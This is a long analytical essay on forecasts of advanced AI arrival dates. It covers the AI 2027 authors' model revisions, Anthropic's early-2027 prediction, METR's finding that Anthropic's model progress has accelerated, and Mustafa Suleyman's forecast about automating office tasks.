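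The host of AXRP asked Lifland whether someone with different intuitions could fit the past data equally well with a model in which the horizon becomes infinite in 2045. Lifland said this problem is unavoidable until forecasters agree on how to extend some trend and what each level of it means. His model is useful for working out what a person's guesses imply, but not for checking whether they are right.

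### AI that does AI research

In December 2025 the group replaced the scenario's models with a single new one. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) mostly avoids the term AGI and uses narrower milestones instead:

- Automated Coder (AC): a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its coding AI.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human team without AI.
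- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI matches or beats the best human experts at almost every cognitive task.

An AC is easier to build than a superhuman coder because it only has to do the work of a company's existing engineers, not that of 30 sped-up copies of each. But it is still hard to identify. In a discussion published by the AI Futures Project, one reader objected that no company really has to choose between losing its engineers and losing its AI, as the definition supposes. Either loss would seriously harm the company, the reader argued, so even Kokotajlo and Lifland might disagree about whether an AC had arrived. One of the authors accepted this and asked for a better idea. Another reader suggested comparing what a company spends on AI with what it pays its staff, which an accountant could check.

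The model tracks two AI research skills, coding to carry out experiments and "research taste" to choose and interpret them. Automating coding helps only up to a point, because experiments also need chips. Lifland thinks the model gives a speed-up of about 15 times if coding becomes infinitely fast. Better taste gets more out of the same chips, so the group expects it to drive any very rapid progress.

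The feedback works as follows. Suppose researchers make AI software ten times more efficient. The better AI has better taste, which makes research 10^M times faster. But good ideas become harder to find, so the next tenfold improvement takes 10^β times as much research. The time it takes is therefore:

time for next improvement = time for last improvement × 10^(β − M)

Each improvement comes sooner than the last if M is larger than β, even without new chips, and takes longer if β is larger. With Lifland's median guesses in December 2025, better taste alone was not quite enough to make each improvement come sooner, and each doubling of the speed-up from AI took 20% longer than the one before. The doublings got faster in 38% of the simulations. In the model behind the scenario, each doubling had taken about 30% less time than the last. Progress can still be fast when β is larger, because companies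 keep buying chips and automated coding helps.

The scenario's model got the early part of this process wrong. In it, software kept improving twice as fast indefinitely if AI doubled the speed of research, but researchers would also use up the easy ideas twice as fast. Lifland gives an extreme example in which AI makes research a million times faster but progress is still slow because the software is already almost as efficient as it can be.

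The code for the second method also had a bug. The authors meant to use a speed-up of 1.87 halfway between 1.1 and 8.5, but the code used 3.06. The bug made the median date about nine months earlier.

Lifland credits two outside critics, Peter Johnson and a blogger called titotal, with helping to find problems in the model, although he thinks titotal was too dismissive of this kind of forecasting in general. With its parameters at Lifland's median values and an accelerating trend, the old time-horizon model predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The new, corrected model predicts one in December 2031. About two of those five additional years come from a smaller estimate of how much AI speeds up research before a superhuman coder arrives. Another year comes from accounting for the limited supply of chips for experiments, one from slower growth in chips and staff, and one from revised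 guesses about other parameters.

### From a model's date to a person's forecast

The authors adjust the model's results to reach their own forecasts. In December 2025 the model gave Lifland a median of late 2030 for an AC, and he moved his own forecast to mid-2032 to allow for unknown mistakes and possible shortages of training data. He had made a similar adjustment in April 2025 and was glad he had. For the period after an AC, he adjusted toward faster progress because the model leaves out AI that designs chips or automates the wider economy.

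Kokotajlo had a strong intuition that an AC was less than five years away, but decided it was probably wrong. He kept the model's median and widened the range on both sides. He put a 9% chance on things "going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a 6% chance on there still being no AGI in 2050.

Most of the difference between Kokotajlo's and Lifland's model results came from two guesses. In April 2026, Kokotajlo's median settings gave a date of June 2028 for an AC. Lifland showed that changing the doubling time from Kokotajlo's 4 months to his own 4.5 moved the date to October 2028. Kokotajlo also thought an AC needed an 80% time horizon of one year, while Lifland thought it needed 125 years. Changing this too moved the date to December 2029, within a month of the date from Lifland's own settings. If the horizon had kept doubling every 4.5 months, making the required horizon 125 times longer would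 have added 31 months, but in this model it added 14.

Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two other ways of forecasting an AC, because they were unhappy with relying on time horizons. Their favourite uses the speed-up that AI gives to programmers. If the part of the speed-up above 1 doubles at a steady rate, then:

months needed = doubling time × log₂[(speed-up needed − 1) ÷ (present speed-up − 1)]

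Kokotajlo guessed a present speed-up of 2, a doubling time of five months and a required speed-up of 20. These figures imply just over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. The present speed-up is uncertain, though. A METR study had found a speed-up of between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR considered too low, while Anthropic's staff estimated theirs at about 4. Starting from 1.2 would give May 2029, and starting from 4 would give September 2027.

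The other new method uses revenue. The leading company's revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The authors guess how much revenue an AC would bring in, then use this trend to estimate when AI will be capable enough to earn it.

All three methods gave Kokotajlo similar dates in the full model, which made him slightly more confident. The same person guessed the parameters for each method, so their agreement is weaker evidence. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* says in a footnote that the authors may have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views, although they tried not to look at the results while choosing the parameters.

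### Later in 2025, earlier in 2026

These are the main revisions. Dates are medians unless the table gives a probability.

| When they made the forecast | Milestone | Kokotajlo | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI, roughly TED-AI | 2028 | 2031 |
| July (Lifland) and August (Kokotajlo) 2025 | AGI, roughly TED-AI | End of 2029 | 2033 |
| January 2026 | TED-AI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
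| January 2026 | AC | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| April 2026 | AC | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| April 2026 | TED-AI | About 18 months earlier than in January | About 18 months earlier than in January |
| August 2026 | AC | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| 10 November 2026 | SAR | Likely in 2027 | Likely in 2027 |
| 10 November 2026 | TED-AI | 35–65% before 2028 (range for all authors) | 35–65% before 2028 (range for all authors) |

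Only rows with the same milestone can be compared. Subtracting one milestone's median from another's is also a misleading way to estimate the time between them. When Lifland spoke to AXRP, his medians for an AC and TED-AI were three years apart, but his median for the time between them was only 1.25 years. Both the wait for an AC and the wait after it could be extremely long, which makes the median of the total wait longer than the sum of the two medians.

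Since August 2026, the forecasts have assumed that progress goes as fast as is technically feasible, with no government intervention to slow it down. The authors hadn't been clear about this before, though some were already assuming it. The change could account for a little of the shift to earlier dates.

These medians have wide uncertainty ranges. In August, Kokotajlo's 80% interval for an AC ran from January 2027 to April 2030, and Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. Both had revised their forecasts by much more before they wrote the scenario. In 2018, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was around 2070, and in 2021, Lifland's was 2060.

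The group says that in 2025 improvements to its model changed its forecasts more than new evidence did, but that in early 2026 the evidence mattered more. METR's newer results impressed Kokotajlo and colleagues, as did the sales of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, which was earning more than $2.5 billion a year nine months after its release. Some researchers they respected at AI companies also kept saying that automated research would come even sooner than the group thought.

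Other forecasters moved their dates in the same directions. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* follows people who have published several forecasts using similar definitions. Most who changed their dates during 2025 made them later, and everyone who changed them between January and April 2026 made them earlier. The author also thought they could guess the direction of the next change. A good forecaster shouldn't be able to do that, because anyone who expects to choose an earlier date next month should choose an earlier date now.

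The November revision came mainly from METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues convert this to a 1.7-times speed-up from AI, which they consider five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November was below 4% even in the version of the model by Kokotajlo, the most bullish author. He had put the chance of an SAR arriving before 2029 at only 50%.

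They then kept only the simulations that matched the 1.7 figure, and the median date for an SAR became February 2027. The date was later when they also required the simulations to match a speed-up of 1.2 in May. They also tried several simple extrapolations. Continuing the recent improvement in research taste gave July or September 2027, and continuing the growth in the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated gave late 2027. Extending the speed-ups reported by staff gave mid-2028.

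A lot therefore depends on one estimate about one company. METR would not have been surprised by a true rate of progress anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Some of the simple extrapolations also use Anthropic's data, so they are not independent confirmation. Lifland and colleagues wrote quickly because they thought the matter was urgent. They warn that the modelling may contain errors, but doubt that any would change the main conclusions.

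They have considered whether their model missed the acceleration because its parameters or its structure were wrong, but haven't reached a strong conclusion. Earlier in the year, a critic at Second Thoughts had noted that, by the group's own estimate, the speed-up from AI was only 17% of what the scenario predicted for that point. One reply was that AI companies' revenue had overtaken the scenario. A speed-up in research is much closer than revenue to what the feedback argument is about, so the critic's objection was good until METR's estimate reversed it.

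In December 2025 the authors corrected a model that exaggerated how much AI would speed up research before it could automate all the coding. Eleven months later, the speed-up was larger than the corrected model had allowed for. The correction was still right, but the group has now made large errors in both directions on the part of the forecast that matters most for an early date. This is a reason to keep a wide range around 2027 as well.

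### The "delay" of January 2026

When the new model came out, several newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had pushed back his forecast of when AI might destroy humanity. The Irish Examiner ran the Guardian's story under the headline *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* and wrote that he had "rolled back his timeline for AI doom". TechCentral.ie reported that he and his colleagues now expected AI to code autonomously in the early 2030s "rather than in 2027", and superintelligence to arrive in 2034.

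In January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a list of errors in such reports. It accused the Guardian, Inc and the Daily Mirror of implying that the authors had been confident about 2027. It also accused the Guardian, the Independent, the Washington Post and the Daily Mirror of comparing the old modal year with a date from the new model at its median settings. The modal year is usually the earlier of the two, so this comparison exaggerates any delay.

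The same four newspapers also treated the date on the group's website as Kokotajlo's forecast. By default, the website used the parameters of Lifland, the other main forecaster, who expects everything to happen later than Kokotajlo does. The newspapers therefore compared the most likely year, used in the scenario, with a median date based on Lifland's estimates.

The newspapers were right that the forecasts had moved later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI, the date by which he gave it even odds of arriving, had moved about two and a half years, from 2028 to December 2030. His median for an AC was late 2029, so "early 2030s" was wrong for him, though it was right for Lifland. The modal year had moved less, and Lifland told AXRP it was still around 2028 or 2029 for both of them.

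The group accepts some responsibility. The website did say that it was using Lifland's parameters, but Kokotajlo is much better known, and the group has since made Kokotajlo's the default. It also concedes that it hadn't reported its old medians or its new modal year very prominently. A journalist would have had to look for those numbers to make the right comparison.

### How much was the title to blame?

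Lifland thinks the title was "a contributing factor" in people's focus on the date. He had expected them to pay less attention to timing. He also sees a benefit, because many readers came away believing that AGI could arrive soon, which was part of the authors' message.

The title probably mattered more than he suggests, partly because the authors' explanations encouraged people to read it as a forecast. AI Futures Project's *Beyond The Last Horizon* explains that two forecasters' curves peaked around 2027, as did other methods, and so "we named the scenario 'AI 2027'". It then says that anyone who has read the title won't be surprised to hear that "our best guess is 2027". The same sentence mentions big error bars, but only a footnote says that the median is later.

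AI 2027 calls AI's progress during 2027 "roughly our median guess". The phrase refers to how fast AI would improve once it could do most of a research engineer's job, but a reader could easily take it to mean that 2027 was the authors' median year. On 22 November 2025, more than seven months after publication, the authors added a plain statement that 2027 was their modal year.

However, AI 2027 warns that its uncertainty grows substantially after 2026, and that the events of 2027 could happen up to five times faster or slower. The accompanying forecasts had intervals extending past 2050. By January 2026, the note about the modal year had been on the website for weeks. The title was also not the reason newspapers mistook Lifland's parameters for Kokotajlo's.

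A title without a year, or one with the authors' median forecasts next to it from the beginning, would have helped with the other two errors. A year on its own looks like a confident prediction, and it gave journalists an obvious number to compare with whatever the group published next.

They made a similar choice in November 2026, when they subtitled their update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All". They write that an SAR will "likely" arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows progress down by much. The lowest estimate in their range for the chance of TED-AI before 2028 is only 35%. The subtitle leaves out the condition, and "after all" suggests that they had once firmly predicted 2027, an impression they had asked newspapers to correct.

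## Anthropic's forecast of powerful AI by early 2027

In March 2025, a month before *AI 2027* came out with a similar date, Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, published a summary of its advice to the White House science office. The company wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, examined the forecast late that year in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* He knew of no other AI company with an official date for AGI. OpenAI had just announced an internal goal of automating AI research by March 2028, but it was unclear to what extent this was a prediction.

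The term "powerful AI" comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. He means a system that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and can prove unsolved theorems, write extremely good novels and build difficult software from scratch. It has all the tools of a person working remotely, including video, a keyboard and the internet, so it can order materials and direct experiments. It works on its own for hours, days or weeks, asking for clarification when needed. Its owner can run millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. Amodei summarizes this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

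This is a much higher standard than OpenAI's "most economically valuable work". A system that did every office job as well as a typical employee would still fall short of it.

### From "could" to "we expect"

Anthropic's summary attributes its forecast to Amodei's essay, but the essay is more cautious. The formal submission to the White House is more cautious too, as Greenblatt points out in a footnote:

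| Document | Wording | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei's essay, 2024 | "could come as early as 2026", or take much longer | None |
| Anthropic's summary, March 2025 | "we expect" it "in late 2026 or early 2027" | Early 2027 |
| Anthropic's submission, March 2025 | "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027" | None |
| Another line of the submission | "will be built during this Administration" | January 2029 |

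If powerful AI doesn't exist by the middle of 2027, the summary will have been wrong but the essay won't, so Anthropic's defenders and critics can each quote the one that suits them. The line about the current administration is the most confident of the four, and Greenblatt thinks it implies a probability of perhaps 80%. But it allows almost two years beyond early 2027, so someone could believe it and still give the earlier date only a 25% chance.

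Jack Clark, one of Anthropic's founders, confirmed in September 2025 that the company still held roughly the early-2027 forecast. The European Commission also drew on Amodei's statements for its own claim about AI and human reasoning.

By the summer of 2026, Anthropic was writing about a different milestone, recursive self-improvement. In *When AI builds itself*, the company writes that "we are not there yet" and that recursive self-improvement isn't inevitable, but that it "could come sooner than most institutions are prepared for". This is a serious warning, but it gives no date, so nobody can grade it as a forecast.

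### What AI would have to do by July 2027

Greenblatt wanted to turn Anthropic's forecast into something that could turn out false. He inferred from Amodei's description that powerful AI would be able to do three kinds of work:

- all or virtually all of AI research and development, without human help and at least as fast as people would do it
- virtually all the remote research work of any one company or laboratory, in most scientific fields
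- the vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough copies to cover perhaps a quarter of such work in America

If AI obviously can't do any of these by the start of July 2027, he counts the forecast as false. The deadline is generous, since he would normally take "early 2027" to end in April.

The item about AI research is the easiest to check, because AI companies will automate their own research as soon as they can and their employees will know if it has happened. Other jobs could take longer to automate, because somebody has to give the AI the knowledge the job requires. A company could keep its best system secret, although Greenblatt expects strong evidence would soon come out.

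Greenblatt also had to guess how confident Anthropic was, and settled on about 50%. Forecasts made with 50% confidence should be wrong half the time, so a single failure wouldn't prove much. Partly for that reason, he looked for earlier milestones that would show whether Anthropic's general picture of progress was right. He also did so because, if Anthropic was right, people needed to know well before 2027.

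### Working backwards from March 2027

Anthropic had published almost no predictions for 2026, so Greenblatt derived some from the *AI 2027* scenario, in which AI reaches roughly the level of powerful AI in September 2027. He judged that AI in October 2025 was about as advanced as the scenario's AI in June 2025. The scenario's remaining 27 months therefore had to fit into the 17 months before March 2027, so he compressed them to about 60% of their length.

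| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | Work AI can do inside the company |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3 times | Half of the tasks that take an engineer 1.5 hours |
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | Most tasks that take a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Most tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | 5 times | Most tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | Not needed | All research engineering |
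| February 2027 | Not needed | All AI research |
| March 2027 | Not needed | Powerful AI |

A speed-up of 3 here means AI is as valuable to the company as having its engineers do all their work, including meetings, three times as fast. The timeline goes from 1.5 hours to two working weeks in eight months. That takes almost six doublings, or one every six weeks, while METR's time horizon was doubling every four to seven months.

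Greenblatt put the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 at about 6%, mainly because the timeline didn't match METR's trend. Extending that trend gave a 50% time horizon of about 16 hours at the end of 2026, when the timeline had AI doing all research engineering.

Greenblatt thought AI would not speed up AI research soon enough to push progress above the trend by early 2027. He estimated that making engineers ten times as fast might speed up overall progress by only 70%. He thought trend-breaking discoveries happen about once a decade. He also found it reasonably likely that more than a year would pass between automating engineering and reaching powerful AI, because the last few missing skills could be the hardest to train.

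He was more sympathetic to an argument from experience. In the spring of 2024, AI could hardly do any programming on its own, and 18 months later it was fairly good at it. Someone who distrusts time horizons could reasonably think that another 18 months would be enough for AI to master it. This argument led him to estimate a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as fast by the end of 2026. One of his readers made the opposite mistake and expected progress to level off by the end of 2025.

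### Between the two forecasts

Greenblatt expected AI in December 2026 to match the table's March 2026 row, with engineers working about 1.75 times as fast and AI usually completing tasks that take a person nearly a day. AI has progressed faster than Greenblatt expected, but more slowly than in the timeline.

He suggested halving METR's figures to estimate the time horizon on real tasks inside an AI company. Halving the one working week reported for GPT-6 Astra gives 20 hours, or two and a half working days, which falls between the March and June rows. Naam compared METR's figures with OpenAI's figures for its own tasks, which suggest a much shorter horizon.

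The prediction in the December row has almost certainly failed. METR found this autumn that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". Anthropic released its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, on 9 November, and wrote in the accompanying safety document that the model did not seem close to being able to stand in for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. That standard is very nearly Greenblatt's AI research test, which AI now has less than seven months to pass. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares the safety document with the company's other statements from the same week.

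On large software projects whose results are easy to check, though, AI has matched or beaten even the steep timeline. Greenblatt had tentatively put October or November 2026 as the date when AI would usually complete enormous projects of this kind from scratch, such as rewriting the compiler for the programming language Rust. By March 2026, Redwood Research estimated that AI's 50% time horizon on easily checked projects needing no new ideas was already between a month and several years. Claude had written a compiler for the language C almost entirely by itself. Greenblatt had also given AI two projects that would take people between 3 and 30 years, with an hour or two of written guidance, and it completed what looked like 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. On a hard AI research problem, it made only about a week's progress because it was bad at finding good ideas and deciding which to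 pursue.

Greenblatt had expected AI's time horizon on easily checked software to be about four times METR's figure, but it turned out to be about 20 times. So he raised his estimate of the chance that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a little under 30%. His median forecast was early 2031 for a slightly easier milestone, the point at which an AI company would be better off firing all its research staff than going back to the AI of 2020. Cotra similarly found that month that forecasts made in January for all of 2026 already looked "much too conservative" on software.

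Commercial growth has also outpaced Greenblatt's forecast. He expected AI companies to be earning about $100 billion a year by May 2027. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, reports that Anthropic alone had revenue of $17.0 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $68 billion. The rest of the industry would need to earn only $32 billion a year to reach his figure.

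Greenblatt was right to doubt Anthropic's date but underestimated progress. In 2025 he wrote that if progress fell between the two forecasts, he would move his dates earlier and Anthropic should probably move its own later. He has since moved his dates earlier. Anthropic's date could still be closer than his. Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd, based on Anthropic's data about its own research, in which Claude leads that research by mid-2027 and comes close to automating it fully by the end of that year. If that happens, Anthropic's forecast will have been wrong by less than a year, while most of the researchers in Grace's surveys will have been wrong by decades.

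### Ninety per cent of the code

Amodei did make one prediction with an early deadline. In March 2025 he said that AI would be writing 90% of the code in three to six months (by September 2025), and that it might be writing practically all of it within a year (by March 2026).

Dario Amodei didn't say whose code he meant when he predicted that AI would write 90% of it. The prediction was clearly wrong if it covered all code. Alphabet reported in 2026 that AI was generating about half of the new code at Google, which had the money and incentive to use AI heavily. The prediction was much closer for Anthropic's own code. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research concluded in late 2025 that AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers added to its permanent software, and a larger share of their single-use scripts. He still thought the prediction had failed, but called the situation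 "somewhat complicated".

A later figure suggests that Anthropic has since passed 90% or come very near it. In the second quarter of 2026, the company's contributors added eight times as much code per day as they did between 2021 and 2024. If each person typed no more by hand than before, people wrote at most an eighth of the code and AI wrote at least 87.5%. They probably typed much less, which would put AI's share higher. If so, Amodei's prediction came true at his own company, perhaps half a year late.

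Even if he had been exactly right, we would have learned little about how soon powerful AI will arrive. In 2025, AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code, but staff thought it made them only 20% to 40% faster. They had always spent much of their time on other work, such as deciding what to build and working out why an experiment failed. AI also makes code so easy to produce that people produce more of it, including code they would never have bothered to write themselves.

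Thomas Kwa of METR tried to work out what eight times as much code means for research. In his example, a researcher spends half the day on code and half on other work, and every result needs both in fixed proportions. If coding took no time, the researcher could spend the whole day on the other work and get twice as much done, which would need only twice as much code. So if Anthropic is producing eight times as much, either the extra code is replacing some of the other work or a lot of it isn't very useful.

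Kwa (2026) makes the big assumption that each line of code is as useful as it was before 2025, and finds that every standard economic model then implies that researchers get more than twice as much done. One reader of Kwa's note said that AI let people test more product ideas, but they found good ones about as often as before. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree with the conclusion, and only Claude checked the mathematics.

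### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Measuring how fast the models improve avoids this problem, because the measure doesn't depend on how much code went into them. METR did this in an assessment published on 5 November 2026, and *AI 2027* moved its dates earlier in response. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), a team equivalent to two and a half full-time people worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. The team interviewed about 15 employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let it use the models for free.

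The team's main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The scores of Anthropic's best models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

Other reasonable ways of analysing the scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Adding other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or that Anthropic tailors its training to benchmarks less than its competitors do. METR thinks the true figure could be as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

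Mowshowitz points out that the unreleased models make it hard to believe that there was a single jump when Anthropic introduced its Mythos models and that the pace otherwise stayed the same. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue this, so outsiders were missing important evidence.

METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration came from AI, with a lot of uncertainty. It is confident that faster growth in Anthropic's computing power wasn't a cause, but thinks that other factors contributed in late 2025. Taking 80% of the increase from 1 to 1.9 gives a speed-up from AI of about 1.7. Greenblatt had expected 1.15 to 1.3 for the year.

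These numbers call for caution because the benchmarks consist of well-specified tasks, on which AI performs best, and models are nearing the top scores on many of them. Chan and Huamani (2026), in the Associated Press story *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, opened by saying that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year before, and mentioned the restriction to well-specified tasks only further down. METR also lacked unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems and unreleased models, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.

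The larger problem is that outsiders cannot check the central judgement. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR writes that the company removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said this information could help other AI developers go faster. The missing material includes estimates of progress in algorithms, forecasts for future models and details of what might slow research down. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. This is one of its most important findings for predicting a date, but readers have to take it on trust. Even the people who saw everything were unsure, because much of the removed evidence "had multiple plausible interpretations".

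METR disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had therefore reviewed the member's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised a company's redactions.

### A threshold that Anthropic met by expecting to

Five days after METR's report, Anthropic told investors that it had passed a threshold in its own safety policy. The disclosure appeared in its *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), part of the paperwork a company must file before selling shares to the American public. Anthropic wrote that it based its decision on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

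The threshold comes from the Responsible Scaling Policy, a set of voluntary safety rules that Anthropic last revised in July 2026. According to Zinner, a company can meet it with a model that could replace all of its researchers, or by observing or expecting a doubling in the pace of AI progress. The new pace must be double both what Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. Automation must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, and progress must be likely to accelerate further if the trend continues.

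Anthropic had been close to this threshold for months. In the public version of its August risk report, it wrote that AI was speeding up research significantly "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version that METR read, where Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the private indicators. It judged in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the company might already have crossed the threshold by 15 July, although most of the researchers involved at both organisations leaned towards thinking it hadn't.

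The estimates are too uncertain for the difference between 1.97 and 2 to matter. The change in Anthropic's wording is more informative. In its first filing, on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it added that this had happened before, and that it might "imminently" meet the threshold. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, and removed a sentence saying that none of its current models met it.

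Acting on expectations makes sense in a safety policy, because benchmark scores show an acceleration only after the research behind it is finished, when it may be too late for precautions. But expectations are much weaker evidence for someone outside the company trying to work out when powerful AI will arrive, since a decision based on Anthropic's forecasts can't confirm them. The company hasn't named the future models it has in mind, or said how much acceleration it expects from them or when.

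The threshold also concerns the pace of progress, whereas powerful AI is a level of ability. If Anthropic had been four years from powerful AI at its old pace, doubling the pace would leave it two years away. Anthropic can therefore be right about the threshold but wrong about early 2027, and its own assessment of Mythos 5.2 suggests that this is the case.

### Sales talk or inside knowledge?

AI companies benefit when people believe that AI will soon do everything. Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold while preparing to sell 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each, to raise $58 billion to $64 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, describes the company's core business plan as "closing the loop", or getting AI to improve AI, and notes that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if it fails. Investors will pay more for the shares if they think this plan is about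 to work.

This objection fits the March 2025 forecast fairly well, because Anthropic stated the date most confidently in a public summary and more carefully in the document meant for officials. It doesn't fit August 2026, when the company told the public that AI's effect was smaller than its private report suggested, which is the opposite of what someone trying to impress investors would do.

Self-interest could explain a high number, a low number or a warning, so it doesn't help anyone decide which of them is true. A cynic could argue that Anthropic had a reason to stay below the threshold, because crossing it brings extra work on security and testing. Warnings in a share prospectus also protect the company if investors sue later. Amodei's essay of 12 September is just as hard to judge by motive. Its call for the industry to slow down seems unlikely to help sell a product, but Mowshowitz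 concludes from the filing that Anthropic won't slow down unless its competitors do.

The better reply is that Anthropic may know more than outsiders do. Mowshowitz argues that people with inside information had been saying loudly for some time that progress was speeding up, and that nobody should have been surprised when METR looked at the same information and agreed. METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration but changed its mind after seeing the private data. Because METR is an outside group with no financial stake, this is good evidence that Anthropic's statements about its pace were more than advertising.

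Inside knowledge is weaker evidence for Anthropic's dates. The company's staff can see how quickly their models are improving, but they too are guessing how much further the models have to go. Amodei had this knowledge when he predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September 2025. Anthropic has also misread its own data at times. In May, METR (2026) found that a staff survey in an earlier risk report provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions.

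Outsiders could judge this much better if they saw what METR saw. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's proposal that Congress subpoena that information.

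## Mustafa Suleyman's 18-month forecast for office work

In February 2026, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would reach "human-level performance on most, if not all, professional tasks". According to The Decoder's *Microsoft AI CEO*, he then said that most tasks in office work done at a computer, such as the work of lawyers, accountants, project managers and marketing staff, "will be fully automated by an AI" within 12 to 18 months. That would be between February and August 2027.

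Human-level performance and full automation are different claims. The first means that AI's work is as good as a person's. The second means that AI does the whole task and nobody has to check or repair the result. Suppose AI drafts an acceptable contract nine times out of ten. Lawyers make mistakes too, so this may well be human-level performance. But if nobody can tell in advance which drafts are bad, a lawyer still has to read them all, and the firm hasn't fully automated the task.

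Suleyman attached his deadline to full automation, which is harder to achieve than the performance he predicted. His sentence about performance has no explicit date, although he probably meant the same period for both. He also said that the tasks "will be" automated, which requires firms to adopt the AI by 2027 as well as the AI being capable of the work. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to take decades.

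### From most tasks to every job

Many headlines made the forecast sound bigger than it was. In Fortune's *Microsoft AI chief gives it 18 months*, Angelo (2026) reported Suleyman's forecast that AI would automate most computer tasks, but the headline said "all white-collar work". *Microsoft's AI boss says AI can replace every white-collar job* includes the full quotation, in which Suleyman says "tasks" twice and never mentions replacing anyone.

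The forecast got a second round of coverage in May. The University of Technology Sydney published a sarcastic commentary saying Suleyman had given people 12 to 18 months "before our jobs are completely absorbed by AI" (UTS, 2026). The entry in the OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards has "jobs" in the title but "tasks" in the summary (OECD's *Microsoft AI Chief Warns of Imminent Automation of White-Collar Jobs* (2026)).

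Automating most tasks does not necessarily eliminate most jobs. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks that take equally long, and AI fully takes over 11 of them, leaving each employee with nine. The firm then needs only 45% of its staff if the amount of work stays the same, but all of them if lower prices bring in about 2.2 times as much work. Suleyman's forecast is compatible with either outcome. His boss, Microsoft's chief executive Satya Nadella, expects something like the second, with new and more demanding tasks appearing as AI automates existing ones.

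### Tasks in June, a later date in December

In June, the host of The Verge's podcast Decoder read the quotation back to Suleyman and asked whether that was still his timeline. Suleyman objected that he had said "tasks", which "does not mean jobs". The host asked again, and Suleyman still didn't confirm the timeline. In Decoder's *Microsoft’s AI chief says superintelligence is near, but won’t take your job*, he says people can "quibble" about whether it will take a few years, a decade or two decades.

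Okemwa (2026), in *Microsoft AI CEO says AI will take over mundane tasks*, presented this as a reversal. Tech.co's *AI Leaders Are No Longer Predicting A 'Jobs Apocalypse'* grouped Suleyman with Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who had softened their own warnings about jobs the month before. Suleyman had little to reverse on jobs, but he did scale back his claim about tasks, which seems to have drawn little attention. In February he spoke of most, if not all, of what professionals do. In June his examples were sending emails and making a PowerPoint, and he thought automation would leave people with the work that needs creativity and judgement.

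In October, Suleyman shared a much lower estimate on X. IT之家's *10年内仅5%* (2026) attributes it to the Nobel-winning economist Daron Acemoglu, who thinks that AI could technically automate about 20% of work but that slow adoption will limit the actual share to about 5% over the next ten years. Neither number is compatible with AI fully automating most office tasks by August 2027. But people do share estimates they disagree with, so the post is weak evidence that Suleyman had changed his mind.

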